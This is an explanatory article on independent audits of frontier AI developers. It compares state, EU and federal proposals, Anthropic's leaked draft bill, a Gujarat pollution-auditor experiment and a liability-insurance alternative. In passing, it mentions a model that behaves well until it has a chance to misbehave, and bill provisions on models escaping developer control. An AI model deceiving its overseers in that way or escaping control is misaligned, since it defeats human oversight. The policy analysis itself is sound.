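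AI companies do not all take the same position on mandatory independent testing. A Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about the proposal.

### What the states and the European Union require

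In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly third-party audit, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted the following year, does not require audits.

| Measure | Outside check | Who picks the checker | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | | In force since January 2026 |
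| New York RAISE Act | None required | | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance | Developer | Signed; audits from January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Developer | Voluntary, but tied to binding rules |
| Connecticut pilot | Optional certification | Company | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Developer | Bill in the House |
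| Anthropic's draft | Assessment by registered evaluators | Developer | Leaked draft, under revision |

The three state laws are otherwise similar. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares them. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they judge and reduce catastrophic risks. In Illinois and California, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's threshold is 100 people. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California.

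Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks only whether the developer has written the framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. A company could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The narrow scope also makes the audit easier to defend, because an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without having to predict disasters.

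Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company that would lose $5 million for each day of delay might find these fines bearable, so the law probably relies more on embarrassment and the developer's wish to comply than on the fines.

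The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's requirements for these models in August 2026.

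Connecticut is trying a voluntary approach in which private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) check AI companies against safety outcomes set by government (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and certification by one would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from injury claims, but it failed in 2026.

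### The federal proposals

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to oversee frontier models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

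The two representatives introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The bill went to two House committees and had not become law by December. Its requirements would increase with company size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large one, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also need a licensed IVO.

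The IVO would have a harder job than the compliance auditor because it would have to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would address the weaknesses of invited testing by giving the IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems and requiring it to report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. It would also have to disclose any important limits on what the IVO had seen.

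If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with possible renewal. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. At the maximum penalty, the hypothetical company that earns $5 million a day from a model would lose money by ignoring the order. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier audits, disclosure and incident reports. Its sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin.

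Anthropic had meanwhile been giving congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. It too would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and the draft sets no standards for them. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

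The draft bill would also make it harder for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

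The draft would require less than Anthropic had called for in public. According to Fathom, Anthropic wrote in a policy framework published in June that "self-assessment is not enough". In it, Anthropic called for licensed evaluators, shared funding for them and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed. But he also considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape their developer's control better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Those provisions suggest that avoiding burdens was not the only aim.

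*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a more innocent account from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas in the form of a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wants to become law. The company promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Fear of an unfriendly government could also explain why Anthropic wanted a court to decide. That fear explains the missing licences less well, since a company worried about political interference would still benefit from trustworthy auditors.

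### Who picks and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the EU code and the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the organisation that checks it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this arrangement can matter. Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to choose and pay a certified private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state pollution regulator.

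Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. About half of them carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
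3. They sent a separate team to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how well their readings matched those of the second team.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below that limit. Under the new system, the share of false passes was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%. The factories also polluted less, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest ones, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to learn the truth.

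Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself.

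The old system already had several of the safeguards that American legislators now propose. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years running and could lose their certificates for false reports. These rules did not prevent the false passes. Auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably weren't taking them.

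Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in January 2015 to assign auditors at random and have their work double-checked, according to the development research organisation 3ie. The regulator, a public body, could do this because it controlled the audit system and earned nothing from the old arrangement, and the factories that gained from that arrangement could not veto the change.

The result doesn't fully transfer to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney again within weeks, and the law limits how much smoke it can emit. Testers can rerun an AI capability test, so surprise checks would work for that part of an audit, but they would work much less well for judging whether a company's precautions are adequate. Random assignment also requires a decent number of qualified evaluators who can be trusted with a company's secrets. Central payment doesn't require this, and a levy on developers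 could fund it now.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. Government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of achieving those outcomes. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislators understand the technology less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) grew out of this proposal.

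Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) rely on licensing to keep the verifiers honest. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that an IVO would have to deliver rigorous results or lose its licence, and that no developer wants a verifier that charges more or is known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer may well consider the most thorough verifier slow, which partly supports the critics' case.

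The FRONTIER Act tries to hold verifiers accountable. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry. These rules are stronger than the old ones in Gujarat, where the regulator barely looked at the audit reports.

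Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that it would be enough. To catch a lenient IVO, officials would need the expertise to challenge its technical judgements and the independence to resist powerful companies. If government had such officials, he points out, it would have much less reason to hand the work to private verifiers. He compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Sellers of securities chose and paid those agencies, which gave the agencies good reason to be generous.

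### Insurance instead of auditors

Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and having the insurers check them. An insurer that approved a careless developer would have to pay for any harm the developer caused, whereas an auditor would lose at most its reputation and its licence. The insurer could hire the same specialists, demand improvements as a condition of cover, and charge more when a developer's systems were hard to inspect. Malpractice insurers similarly gave anaesthetists a discount for following monitoring standards.

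Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1-in-100 chance each year that a developer's models will cause $1 billion of harm. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average and has to charge at least that. If better security cut the chance to 1 in 200, the insurer could take $5 million off the premium. The developer would have a reason to pay for that security if it cost less than $5 million a year.

The arrangement fails for disasters that would cost far more than the insurer could pay. Suppose there is also a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the insurer has $20 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the risk adds only $2 million to the premium because the insurer can't lose more than its $20 billion. Weil acknowledges that in such cases an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep public oversight for these risks and make insurers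 disclose their assessments, with liability for false ones. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, and letting courts award punitive damages after a near miss.

Weil argues that the same precautions reduce the risk of both ordinary losses and catastrophes. Better protection against theft and closer monitoring of AI agents could plausibly prevent ordinary losses and some catastrophes. It is less clear that the argument holds for dangers that give little warning, such as a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

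Critics also doubt that insurers could set a sensible price without past claims. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of losses, and nuclear reactors after 1957, when none had melted down. The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because the Price-Anderson Act of that year also capped the industry's liability. Car and malpractice insurers learn from many claims every year, but an insurer of frontier developers might go a long time without a large claim and discover that its prices were wrong only when one arrived.

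Developers could still shop around for insurers, as they now do for testers, and some insurers might underprice the risk to win a large client. Weil argues that an insurer that did this would pay for its mistake, at least for losses small enough for it to survive. He thinks Congress could require the insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act.
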